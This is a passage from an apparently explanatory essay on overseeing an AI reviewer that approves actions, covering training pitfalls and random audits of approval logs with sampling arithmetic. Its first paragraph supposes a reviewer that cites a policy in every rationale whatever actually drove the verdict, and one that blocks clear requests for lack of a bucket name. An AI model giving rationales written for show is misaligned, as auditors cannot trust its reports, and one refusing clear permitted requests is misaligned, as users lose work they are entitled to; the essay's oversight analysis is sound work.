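Both effects could occur in an AI reviewer. If a deployer trains its reviewer on auditors' ratings, the model may learn to cite storage policy 3 in every rationale, whatever led to the verdict. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is evidence that training can do this. The reviewer might also start blocking clear requests that don't contain the bucket's name, because an auditor might not accept them as consent.

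Nguyen still thinks the benefits of transparency outweigh its drawbacks where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. For AI approvals, the deployer can reduce these drawbacks by grading only the verdicts during training, and auditors can check the facts that a rationale cites instead of judging how well it reads.

### Random audits

Random audits address both records that nobody reads and reasons written for show. Bovens notes that accountability also works by prevention. A deployer that expects questions about any approval has a reason to keep all its records in order. The auditor should choose the sample only after receiving a checkpoint of the log, so that the deployer can't rewrite the selected records first.

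Support for such audits comes mainly from experience in fields such as accounting and from arithmetic. Suppose an outside auditor reads a random 1% of 50,000 approvals each month. At ten minutes each, 500 approvals would take about 83 hours. If a fault causes 40 bad approvals a month, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Over six months it rises to about 91%, though the auditor must still recognise a bad approval when reading one.

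A single bad approval would have only a 1% chance of being selected. Deletions are a small share of all approvals, so the auditor could read every deletion whose target the user hadn't named. The invented log had 15 of these in three months, and reading them would have taken two and a half hours.
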